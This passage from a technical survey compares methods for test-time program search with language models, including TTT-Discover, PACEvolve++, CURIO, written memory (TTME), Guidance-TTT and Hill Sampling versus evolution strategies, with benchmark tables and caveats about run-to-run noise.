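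For example, suppose four programs have scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 5. The exponentials are about 12.2, 12.2, 20.1 and 148.4, and their average is 48.2. Dividing each exponential by the average gives the weights below. The last column shows GRPO's advantages for the same scores.

| Score | Weight | Entropic advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.73 |
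| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.58 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 1.70 |

Both methods make the best program more likely and the others less likely. They differ most in how they treat the program that scored 0.6. GRPO lowers its probability a third as strongly as it lowers the probability of the programs that scored 0.5, while the entropic objective lowers it more than three-quarters as strongly. The entropic objective behaves like ordinary training on the average when β is very small. As β becomes very large, the weights approach 0, 0, 0 and 4, so only the best program counts.

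The actual update favors the best program even more, because it divides each exponential by the average of the others in the group. With only four programs, this raises the best one's advantage from 2.08 to about 9. The effect is weaker in a group of 64.

A fixed β is hard to choose. Late in a run, the scores in a group may differ by only 0.0001. With β at 2, every weight would then be within about 0.0002 of 1, and the model would learn almost nothing. But with a large β, one lucky program can dominate the update early in the run.

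TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group. It chooses the β that makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights ln 2, or about 0.69. Sharing all the weight equally among half the rollouts would give the same divergence. In the example, a β of 5 gives a divergence of 0.60, so the method would raise β to about 5.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten would divide β by ten and leave the weights unchanged. As with GRPO, only the relative spacing of the scores matters, so noise in nearly equal scores can still have a large effect.

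A separate KL penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. It subtracts λ log(π/π₀) from the advantage, where π is the output's current probability and π₀ is its probability under the original model. Most tasks use λ = 0.1, so if an output has become ten times as likely, the penalty reduces its advantage by 0.23.

### Results in four fields

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a rank-32 adapter, for about $500 per problem. The 50 steps of 512 rollouts add up to 25,600 attempts, the same number they gave best-of-N and OpenEvolve. The last column of the table shows the best result from other people or systems at the time.

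| Task | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 (microseconds) | 9,220 | not reported | 2,198 | 4,531 |
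| TriMul kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | 5,390 | not reported | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| AtCoder fishing contest (higher is better) | 554,171 | not reported | 567,062 | 566,997 |
| AtCoder production contest (higher is better) | 772,429,752 | not reported | 848,414,228 | 848,373,282 |
| Cell data, PBMC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Cell data, Tabula (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

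TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 in every row. On the minimum overlap problem, it improved AlphaEvolve's bound by 0.000048, 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record. Plain sampling with the same model improved AlphaEvolve's bound by 0.000018, so more than a third of the gain required no training or reuse.

Plain sampling didn't match the human record of 1.50973 on the first autocorrelation problem. TTT-Discover reached its answer by changing methods several times. Its early programs used gradient-based optimization and reached about 1.510. Later ones switched to linear programming, which lowered the bound to about 1.504, and the final improvements came from focusing on the constraints closest to their limits. Plain sampling would have had to find all of these ideas in a single attempt.

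TriMul is a matrix operation in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained only on running times from the H100 chip, but the resulting kernels also beat the best human entries on three other chips, and the A100 kernel was about twice as fast as the best human one. The organizers of the kernel competition said the strategy was similar to the best human solutions but better executed. They also warned that its reduced numerical precision, which the rules allow, could cause instability in full workloads. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover didn't beat the best human entry.

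The AtCoder tasks are past programming contests in which entrants write heuristics for hard optimization problems. TTT-Discover's programs would have won both. In the fishing contest, TTT-Discover started from an AI-written program that would have placed fifth, and its final program scored only 65 points more than the winner's 566,997. In the production contest, it started from scratch and beat an earlier AI agent by only 0.005%. Plain sampling was far behind in that contest, which suggests that making many successive improvements helps on this task.

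The cell data task is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The search started from MAGIC, an established method, and used one dataset for training and two others for the final test. OpenEvolve came within 0.02 of TTT-Discover on both test datasets. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the result, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to better biological insights.

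OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage throughout because its long prompts left too little room in the context window, and many responses were cut off. TTT-Discover guarded against this by making the model stop reasoning and write its final program while there was still space. OpenEvolve might have done better with shorter prompts or a larger context window, so its results here are weak evidence that training beats a good search with a frozen model.

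### Which parts of TTT-Discover matter

The ablations on the TriMul kernel are more informative because every version used the same model and budget. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off training and reuse, and also changed the objective and the rule for choosing a starting solution. The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Choice of starting solution | Best running time (microseconds) |
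|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Best solution, or a random one 10% of the time | 1,329 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| No training | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | No reuse | 5,329 |

Training on the average reward saved 75 microseconds over no training. The entropic objective saved 577 microseconds with a fixed β and 858 with an adaptive β. On this kernel, most of the benefit of training came from the choice of objective. The rule for choosing a starting solution mattered less, since even the simpler rule produced a kernel faster than the best human one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran each version once, and they note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

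ThetaEvolve's GRPO also optimizes the average reward, yet it clearly helped the 1.5B model pack circles, possibly because the small model was still far from the record. When most programs are poor, raising the average also makes better programs more likely, but near a record, progress depends on rare improvements.

To compare the two systems more directly, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size as ThetaEvolve's. TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation problem, compared with 1.50681 for ThetaEvolve, and 0.9472 on the second, compared with 0.9468. It also used fewer attempts, 25,600 instead of 33,280. But each of its programs could run for ten minutes or more, while ThetaEvolve's had less than six, so the training method may not explain all of the difference.

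Neither comparison shows whether the model has to store what it learns in its weights, a question that Liu and colleagues' written memory addresses.

### When each test takes twenty minutes

Testing 512 programs per step is practical only when each test is quick. In *PACEvolve++*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested just eight programs per step on problems where a single test could take up to 20 minutes. The tasks were balancing the workload of a large language model across chips, predicting which video a user will watch next, and predicting how combinations of mutations affect a protein.

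Small models often failed to implement their own ideas for these tasks, so a low score could mean a bad idea or a bug. PACEvolve++ therefore uses a small model, the advisor, only to propose ideas and pick one to test, and has Gemini 3.1 Pro write the code. Training changes only the advisor, which has 4 or 8 billion weights.

Small groups also make training less stable. Suppose one program in a group outscores the rest, which are tied. Under TTT-Discover's rule for β, that program receives about 31% of the weight in a group of 64 but about 63% in a group of eight, however small its lead. In the smaller group, the update therefore depends mostly on one program, whose lead may be due to noise. GRPO has a related problem late in a run, when it magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal programs. Yan and colleagues observed sudden jumps in the size of GRPO's updates and found that the entropic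 objective repeatedly made the advisor's outputs less varied.

They handle this by changing the objective during the run. The objective starts as each program's score relative to the group mean and gradually shifts to a measure of how much the program improves the best result. This measure is calculated over every set of four programs from the group of eight. A program earns credit only for the sets in which it scores highest, in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. The three weakest programs can never score highest in a set of four, so differences among them have no effect.

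The method rescales both measures to the same spread, so at the start its advantages are nearly the same as GRPO's. It skips an update when the scores are so close that their differences are probably numerical noise.

The table shows combined scores with the 8B advisor, calculated from the paper's separate metrics. All four versions used the same surrounding search, so the entropic column shows how TTT-Discover's objective performs without its PUCT rule or large groups.

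| Task (higher is better) | PACEvolve++ | GRPO | Entropic | Best-of-four credit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.247 | 0.269 |
| Video recommendation | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| Protein mutations | 0.649 | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.622 |

PACEvolve++ scored 2% to 5% higher than GRPO. With the 4B advisor, its lead ranged from 1% on video recommendation to 9% on load balancing. The runs were too expensive to repeat, so the smaller differences could be luck. Compared with the same search without training, PACEvolve++ reached a similar score on load balancing with half the budget and found better solutions on the other two tasks.

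### Rewarding unfamiliar steps

An objective that favors the best scores can make the model abandon an idea that scores poorly at first but would improve with more work. To try to prevent this, *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover.

Each token the language model writes changes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. CURIO trains a small second network to predict the next state from the current state and the new token. A large prediction error suggests that the model has done something unfamiliar. CURIO converts each error into a bonus, which is positive if the error is larger than average and negative if it is smaller. The bonus applies only where the model wrote something other than its most likely token, so it affects choices the model could easily have made differently. It shrinks to a tenth of its initial strength by the end of the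 run.

Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with a version of TTT-Discover that had the same settings but no bonus. They used Qwen3 models of three sizes and averaged three runs of each. Each cell shows the score without the bonus, then with it.

| Task | 8B | 14B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380995 → 0.380932 | 0.380979 → 0.380919 | 0.380918 → 0.380880 |
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.50546 → 1.50513 | 1.50608 → 1.50591 | 1.50376 → 1.50315 |
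| Hadamard (higher is better) | 0.5809 → 0.6048 | 0.5864 → 0.6061 | 0.7846 → 0.9284 |
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598 → 2.63598 | 2.63598 → 2.63598 | 2.63598 → 2.63598 |
| Cell data, Tabula (higher is better) | 0.6468 → 0.7165 | 0.7012 → 0.7218 | 0.7254 → 0.7408 |

The biggest relative gain was 18.3%, on the Hadamard problem with the largest model. On the circles, both versions had already reached the record. The bonus also improved the average score on the second and third autocorrelation problems and on the other cell dataset at every model size.

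For most tasks, Feng and colleagues chose the bonus strength by testing the 14B model on those same tasks, which favors CURIO in the 14B column. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks. They report only averages, so it is hard to tell how much the runs varied. But the improvement appeared at all three model sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

It is less clear why the bonus helps. CURIO's programs were usually more varied than those from TTT-Discover, but the measure of variety compares their length, number of lines and set of characters. Two programs can differ in all three and still use the same algorithm. The ablations changed the strength of the bonus, the design of the second network and the internal states it reads, but none replaced the prediction errors with random numbers of a similar size. That test would have shown whether curiosity matters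 or any disturbance to the training would help.

The runs without the bonus also repeat TTT-Discover with different models. At both 8B and 14B, TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 and OpenEvolve on average on all six mathematical problems. It was less reliable on the cell data, where the 8B version scored 0.6468 on Tabula, compared with 0.6785 for OpenEvolve. ThetaEvolve did well on the cell data at 8B, scoring 0.7207 on Tabula, slightly better than CURIO. But at 14B it did worse than best-of-25,600 on four of the six mathematical problems, including the circles, where it averaged 2.62491, compared with 2.63439 for best-of-25,600. Adding training to a search can therefore give worse results than sampling from the original model, perhaps because settings that suit one model don't suit another.

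## Written memory compared with weight updates in the same search

During a search with training, the archive stores good programs and the adapter stores what the model has learned from their scores. Liu and colleagues tested whether written notes could replace the adapter. Their method, Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME, October 2026), runs the TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve searches with their original rules for choosing parents, updating the archive and checking solutions. It replaces the weight updates with notes to the frozen model on what has worked and failed so far. This is the closest test to a direct comparison of feedback in the prompt with weight updates.

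### Two kinds of notes

TTME keeps two memories, both empty at the start of a run. The model that writes the programs also writes the notes, and it updates both memories every two search steps.

The first, Guideline Memory, contains practical lessons, mostly about making code run. The model reads a summary of recent attempts, including scores and error messages, and proposes up to three one-line lessons. Each lesson covers when it applies, why the problem or improvement occurs, and what to do. For example, one lesson is that NumPy's function for drawing normal random numbers doesn't accept a `dtype` argument, so the model should convert the result afterward.

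An ordinary program compares each new lesson with the stored ones. If the words two lessons share make up at least half of all the distinct words in the pair, the program keeps the old text and adds one to that lesson's count. It stores up to 24 lessons, giving priority to those with the highest counts, and drops any that the model hasn't proposed again for more than 20 steps. A lesson that prevents an error may expire, because the model may stop proposing it once the error no longer appears in the summaries.

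Strategy Memory contains ideas that raised scores. When a valid program beats its parent, the model reads both programs, their scores and the differences between the two programs, and writes a short note on the idea behind the change. The instructions forbid function and variable names, so that the note also makes sense for programs written differently. According to one note, when several points tie for the highest peak of a function, the program should average their gradients rather than follow only one.

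The model then combines notes about the same idea into one entry that describes the idea, how programs have applied it, and which kinds of program each approach suits. The model has to infer which part of a change raised the score, as Fu and colleagues pointed out about score histories, so some entries may attribute the gain to the wrong idea.

### From a strategy to an instruction

For each parent program, TTME turns a strategy into an instruction in three steps:

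1. The model reads the parent's code, its recent scores, the strategies already tried on its ancestors, and a summary of every stored strategy. It picks the one most likely to help. If several look equally good, it prefers one that no other parent has received in the same step.
2. In a separate call, the model reads the full entry and the parent's code, and writes two to four sentences on what to change. If no stored strategy is suitable, it proposes a new idea.
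3. The model writes half of the parent's new versions with this instruction and half without it. Both halves receive the guidelines.

One entry, for example, describes refining a solution with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimizer that can keep values within bounds. Some programs had run it after their last increase in resolution, and others before a further increase. For one parent, the model wrote an instruction to run L-BFGS-B for a few hundred steps right after the second increase, then finish with a short run of another optimizer, Adam.

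### Memory led in all nine comparisons

In the table below, the searches without adaptation still reuse earlier programs, but have neither weight updates nor notes.

| Search, model and problem | No adaptation | Weight updates | Written memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B, minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B, first autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
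| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B, second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b, minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b, first autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b, second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
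| ThetaEvolve, 8B, second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B, third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B, Hadamard (higher is better) | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Written memory had the best score in all nine rows. Weight updates beat no adaptation in seven of them. They practically tied with no adaptation on the first autocorrelation problem with Qwen3-8B, and did slightly worse than no adaptation on the second with ThetaEvolve. In the TTT-Discover search, written memory passed the final score of weight updates within the first 25 of 50 steps on all three problems with both models.

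Written memory and weight updates both raised the share of programs that ran and gave a valid answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that memory also helps the search combine ideas from different branches. They counted how often the search chose a parent that had kept an idea from its own parent and added one first tried elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, such parents made up 10.2% of those chosen with memory and 8.2% with weight updates on the first autocorrelation problem, and 24.7% and 18.6% on the second.

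They also removed each memory in turn, using gpt-oss-120b. The last row of this table repeats the scores for weight updates.

| Version | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | Minimum overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both memories | 1.502745 | 0.960784 | 0.380862 |
| Strategies only | 1.505644 | 0.958506 | 0.380865 |
| Guidelines only | 1.505981 | 0.956493 | 0.380864 |
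| Neither | 1.505966 | 0.953682 | 0.380946 |
| Weight updates | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 0.380876 |

Either memory alone gives almost the whole gain on minimum overlap, but neither helps much without the other on the first autocorrelation problem. The two memories may work differently on different problems, but single runs could also produce this difference by chance. With only one memory, TTME does worse than weight updates on both autocorrelation problems, so its lead there depends on having both memories.

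### Half the time and a sixth of the computation

Liu and colleagues measured how much computation each method used with Qwen3-8B in the TTT-Discover search. The figures are in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) and include the calls that write and select the notes.

| Problem | Hours, weight updates | Hours, memory | ExaFLOPs, weight updates | ExaFLOPs, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
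| First autocorrelation | 11.76 | 5.36 | 29.47 | 4.53 |
| Second autocorrelation | 12.73 | 6.66 | 33.09 | 5.69 |
| Minimum overlap | 11.67 | 4.85 | 26.21 | 4.15 |

Written memory took 48% to 58% less time and 83% to 85% less computation than weight updates, even though the updates trained only an adapter. Each update still has to pass all the generated text through the full model again.

The hours don't include the time spent running the programs, which can take up to 1,000 seconds each. If that added ten hours to both runs on the first autocorrelation problem, the time saving would fall from 54% to 29%, but the saving in GPU computation would stay the same.

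### Adding training to memory made it worse

In a further test with Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues used memory and weight updates together.

| Adaptation | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | Minimum overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944771 | 0.380957 |
| Weight updates | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Memory | 0.949248 | 0.380927 |
| Both | 0.944141 | 0.380944 |

On both problems, combining written memory with weight updates did worse than either method alone, and on the second autocorrelation problem it did worse than no adaptation. One possible reason is that the trained model also wrote and selected the notes. Training rewarded it only for programs, so it may have become worse at writing and selecting notes. Having the original model handle the notes would test this explanation.

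Improving the prompt and updating the weights can work well together in other settings. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained models on sets of tasks while improving the prompt, then tested every combination of original or trained weights with the original or improved prompt. Trained weights with the improved prompt did best on two of three tasks. On the third, a set of mathematics problems, almost all of the gain came from the weights. The poor result for the combination in TTME may therefore be specific to its design, or to training on a single problem.

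### Borrowed scores and tiny gaps

Liu and colleagues ran the searches with memory and those without adaptation themselves, but took the scores for weight updates from the original papers. On minimum overlap with Qwen3-8B, memory leads by only 0.000005. Feng and colleagues ran TTT-Discover three times with a model of that size and got an average of 0.380995. That is 0.000063 worse than the published score, a difference more than ten times as large as memory's lead.

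With gpt-oss-120b, memory scores better than training by 0.000014 on the same problem. The search without adaptation scored 0.380945, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reached a better score, 0.380906, by plain sampling with the same model and number of attempts. Either reusing programs hurts results on this problem, or scores can differ between runs by more than the gap between memory and training.

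The ThetaEvolve comparison has a different problem. Wang and colleagues ran each version with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and the table shows their best result with training. TTME was run only once, which puts it at a disadvantage. But its baseline without adaptation also comes from a single run, which scored 0.947375 on the second autocorrelation problem. None of the original three frozen runs exceeded 0.9433 after the same number of steps, though one used the same seed. The gap between these baselines is about five times the 0.0008 that memory added.

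Memory's most convincing win is on the third autocorrelation problem, where its 1.464 is well ahead of both the best of the three trained runs (1.493) and their average (1.521). Its lead in all nine rows is also some evidence in its favor. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a given method would win all nine only once in 512 times. That calculation doesn't account for differences in setup between the research groups, which could favor the same method every time.

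The extra model calls are a smaller concern. In the TTT-Discover search, selecting and adapting strategies takes about 16 calls per step, compared with 512 for writing the programs. Reading each improved program takes more calls, but the computation figures include all of these. TTME therefore uses much less computation than training, although the search without adaptation could have used the computation for these calls to write more programs.

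The results are good evidence that notes can match weight updates on these mathematical problems at a much lower cost, but weaker evidence that notes are better. Liu and colleagues didn't test TTME on the TriMul kernel, which would be a harder test because training clearly helped there.

### Where lessons are stored and what they contain

TTME and TTT-Discover differ in what they learn from each program as well as where they store it. When a program crashes, TTT-Discover gives it a score of zero and makes the model less likely to generate it. TTME can also record the error message and the fix. When a program improves on its parent, TTT-Discover makes the model more likely to generate the whole program, while TTME has the model compare the two versions and describe the useful change. If TTME does better, it could be because notes store lessons better than weights do, or because its lessons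 contain more information.

*Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from prompts into weights, distinguishes what a system learns from experience, where it stores the result, and how it makes the update. TTME and weight updates differ on all three.

One way to separate these effects is to keep the storage fixed and vary the feedback. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a frozen model, Mistral Large, on 97 simulated requests from bank customers. The model tried each request four times and could already search the bank's policy documents. Notes based only on whether each attempt had succeeded raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without notes, and notes that could also draw on the correct sequence of actions after a failure raised it to 2.6 times.

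More informative feedback can therefore make a large difference even when all the lessons are stored in written notes. The difference may not be as large on new tasks, because the model received the same requests again after seeing the solutions. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

The opposite experiment would keep the feedback the same and change where it is stored. Researchers could train an adapter until the model behaves without TTME's notes as it did with them. If the adapter then did as well as the notes, TTME's advantage would come from the content of its lessons. A simpler test would limit the notes to scores, leaving out error messages and code comparisons.

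Even then, the method that learns faster might not be the one that can reach the best results. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly choose from ready-made prompts and adapters. It distinguishes between how well a system chooses and how good its best option is. Suppose the best prompt fails on 30 of 100 questions, and the best combination of prompt and adapter fails on 20. A system that chooses only prompts might fail on 32, while one that chooses both might fail on 27. The first system chose better, because it had two more failures than its best option while the second had seven more, but the second answered more questions correctly.

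Kim and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen3.5-9B on Spider, a database query benchmark. Choosing only the prompt came closer to the best available option but produced more failures because the options were weaker. Similarly, TTME's fast start doesn't show that a frozen model with notes would stay ahead in a much longer search.

### Training only the adviser

Guidance-TTT (October 2026) uses both methods but applies them to different models. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to suggest changes, while a stronger frozen model writes the code. Yan and colleagues had divided the work similarly in PACEvolve++.

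At each step, the search picks eight parent programs with TTT-Discover's selection rule. For each parent, the small model, or adviser, reads a summary of the program, a summary of its latest change, and its score, then writes 16 suggestions. The frozen model applies each suggestion to the parent's full code, and the evaluator scores the result. Training on those scores with TTT-Discover's objective updates only the adviser's rank-32 adapter. A run has 30 steps and produces 3,840 programs.

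GLM-5.2 wrote the code. The adviser was Qwen3-8B on the first two tasks below and Qwen3-14B on the other two. In polyomino packing, irregular pieces made of squares must fit into a small rectangle, and the score is the percentage of the space filled. Lasso is a statistical method that fits a linear model with few active variables, and faster solvers score higher.

| Task | Guidance-TTT | TTT-Discover | OpenEvolve | Best in earlier papers |
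|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyomino packing (higher is better) | 91.89 | 83.72 | 78.36 | 89.40 |
| Lasso solver (higher is better) | 0.1739 | 0.1368 | 0.1402 | 0.1243 |
| AtCoder production contest (higher is better) | 850,082,731 | 848,414,228 | 809,885,724 | 849,325,750 |
| TriMul kernel (microseconds) | 1,129 | 1,262 | 2,152 | 1,131 |

Guidance-TTT had the best result in every row, but TTT-Discover used a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and OpenEvolve, which used the same model, GLM-5.2, ran for only 500 iterations. In a later test on 11 new real datasets, the Lasso solver met the accuracy limit on all 11, while the best solver from earlier work met it on nine. On those nine, the new solver was 1.28 times as fast on average.

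A second set of runs, all with Qwen3-8B, helps show what training the adviser contributed.

| Version | Polyomino packing (higher is better) | TriMul kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained adviser | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained adviser that also reads about a second program | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to write the whole program | 41.63 | 9,665 |

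Training the adviser added seven points on polyomino packing. The best program from the run with the trained adviser builds a packing, then refines it by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts worse packings. The best program from the run with an untrained adviser builds packings in a similar way but has no such refinement stage.

On the kernel, training saved only 31 microseconds, which may be measurement noise. When Jiang and colleagues timed the trained adviser's kernel again in a separate batch, it took 71 microseconds longer (1,297 instead of 1,226).

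Training Qwen3-8B to write whole programs gave far worse results, but that version also didn't use GLM-5.2. Even with an untrained adviser, GLM-5.2 scored 84.85 on polyomino packing, so most of the gap comes from having a stronger model write the code. Even a small change to the prompt, adding a summary and score from a second program, lowered the polyomino packing score by almost ten points but sped up the kernel by more than training had. Each version was run only once, so chance could explain part of these differences.

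The untrained adviser in this experiment also reads only about the current parent, whereas TTME's strategy selection is in effect an untrained adviser with notes from the whole search. With TTME's notes, the experiment's adviser would be a stronger alternative to training, and the comparison would better test whether an adviser needs training at all.

### A good suggestion can still score zero

Splitting the work only partly solves the problem of deciding what a score should reward, because the adviser receives the score of the finished program. A coding mistake by the other model can therefore count against a good suggestion. In the polyomino run, 10.5% of programs failed to compile. At one step, the adviser suggested nearly the same change twice for the same parent. The program written from one suggestion used variables before defining them and scored zero, while the other program worked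 and scored 91.3. The update treated the suggestion behind the failed program as bad. TTME could have recorded the compile error as a lesson about code without marking the idea as bad.

### A cheaper run with fewer programs

To compare costs, Jiang and colleagues also ran polyomino packing with gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model. Guidance-TTT, with an 8B adviser, scored 83.19 for about $120, while TTT-Discover, which trained gpt-oss-120b itself, scored 83.72 for about $283.

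Guidance-TTT produced 3,840 programs at about 3.1 cents each, and TTT-Discover produced 25,600 at about 1.1 cents each. Guidance-TTT was cheaper overall because it needed fewer programs to reach a similar score. The comparison doesn't include TTT-Discover's score after its first $120, which might already have been close to its final result.

The choice of frozen model mattered more than training the adviser. With the same 8B adviser and number of steps, gpt-oss-120b scored 83.19, GPT-5.4 scored 85.32 and GLM-5.2 scored 91.89. GLM-5.2 scored 84.85 with an untrained adviser, which was still higher than gpt-oss-120b with a trained one.

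## A simple frozen-model search compared with evolution strategies

Hill Sampling, a method from September 2026, keeps only the best program found so far and repeatedly asks a frozen model to edit it. It uses no archive, notes or training. Its developers compared it with evolution strategies, which change a model's weights without calculating gradients, and with many additions that other searches use.

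### Edit the best program and keep the winner

Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes N edits of the incumbent, all from the same prompt.
2. The evaluator runs each edited program once.
3. The best edit becomes the new incumbent if it scores at least as high as the old one. Otherwise, the old one stays.

Write x for the incumbent, y* for the best of the N edits and R for the score. The update rule is:

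x′ = y* if R(y*) ≥ R(x), otherwise x′ = x

The new incumbent's score is therefore the larger of R(y*) and R(x), so it is never lower than R(x). Suppose the incumbent is a packing program that scores 2.61. Of four edits, three score 2.58, 2.60 and 2.62, and the fourth crashes. The edit that scores 2.62 becomes the incumbent. If the next four edits all score below 2.62, the model edits the same program again, and random sampling produces new edits.

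The guarantee holds only if a program gets the same score every time. Running times vary, so one lucky measurement could make a slower program the incumbent.

Hill Sampling's prompt contains the task, the incumbent program's code and the evaluator's code, but not the incumbent's score. The score only determines which program the model edits next, as in HERO, but Hill Sampling doesn't test combinations of edits.

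### Training by random changes to the weights

Evolution strategies (ES) make many copies of a model, add different random noise to the weights of each, and score what each copy produces. They then move the original weights toward the copies that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks this way to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their update is:

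θ′ = θ + α / (nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. Fᵢ is the score of the copy with weights θ + σεᵢ, n is the number of copies, and α is the learning rate.

ES often tests each noise list twice, once adding it to the weights and once subtracting it. If adding it gives a packing score of 2.60 and subtracting it gives 2.50, the update moves the weights in the direction of the noise. If a second list gives 2.54 when added and 2.58 when subtracted, the update moves the weights against that noise, but less strongly. The Hill Sampling experiments used 32 such pairs per update and standardized the differences, much as GRPO standardizes scores.

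Evolution strategies (ES) also update the weights, but not in the way TTT-Discover does. ES changes all the model's weights instead of training an adapter, and it needs only the scores, whereas a policy gradient also requires computing how each weight affects the probability of the output. Salimans and colleagues point out that ES may have an advantage when many actions lead to a score, because the noise in a policy gradient grows with the number of actions, unlike the noise in an ES update. This could matter for language models, since each token is an action and a program can be thousands of tokens long.

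ES can also train language models well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With only 30 noisy copies per update, ES raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 32.5%. ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tested.

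But ES raises the average score of the noisy copies, so it has the same conflict with record hunting as ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Three problems with three models

The Hill Sampling paper reports tests on the 26-circle problem, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, and a problem about sums and differences of sets, with a different open model for each. Every method got three random seeds and the same number of model outputs.

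The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives each difference once, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives −2 twice. For very large n, a program looks for a function that describes how densely A fills each part of the range. The function's score is an upper bound on the number of times the most common difference occurs, divided by n, so a lower score is better.

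Hill Sampling was the strongest method on circle packing and among the strongest on minimum overlap. Its packing beat the best strictly valid one in earlier papers, but by less than 0.00000001, and another group posted a slightly better packing online at about the same time. On minimum overlap, where lower is better, Hill Sampling reached 0.380898, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380924.

All the methods practically tied on the sets problem. The task is to find a set of whole numbers U, including 0, with many more differences than sums between its members. The score is:

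1 + log(number of differences / number of sums) / log(2 × largest member + 1)

The set {0, 1, 3}, for example, has seven differences, from −3 to 3, and six sums, so it scores about 1.079, or 93% of AlphaEvolve's reference score of 1.1584. Hill Sampling and the other methods all reached about 95% of the reference score, only slightly more than this three-number set.

The starting program probably limited the scores, because it searched only among numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can have members in the millions. In a separate run with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers removed the starting program and added a hint about the size and sparseness of good sets. That run reached 99% of the reference score. Its time limit was also different, so the hint may not explain the whole gain, but changing the search method in the main comparison made a much smaller difference.

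From the start, the circle prompt gave the target of 2.635 and suggested placing larger circles in the middle. These hints make Hill Sampling's record weaker evidence of what the method can do alone, but they don't undermine the comparison between methods with the same prompt.

### Training raised the average but not the best score

In circle packing, a higher ES learning rate raised the final average score, but the best single packing came from a learning rate of zero. With a rate of zero, the search samples from noisy copies of the model without updating the original weights. In a further test with larger noise and a learning rate ten times as high, the average rose faster but the best score fell.

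This directly measures the conflict between a good average and one excellent output. The same conflict appeared on the minimum overlap problem without any training. Always choosing the model's most likely token gave the best average, but ordinary random sampling gave the best single result.

The way the researchers tuned ES may have put training at a disadvantage. They first chose the noise size that gave the best maximum score without training, then looked for a learning rate that was stable with it. In the basic version, each noisy copy also generated only one program, with randomly sampled tokens, so it could score well because of better weights or lucky sampling. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by having each copy always choose its most likely token.

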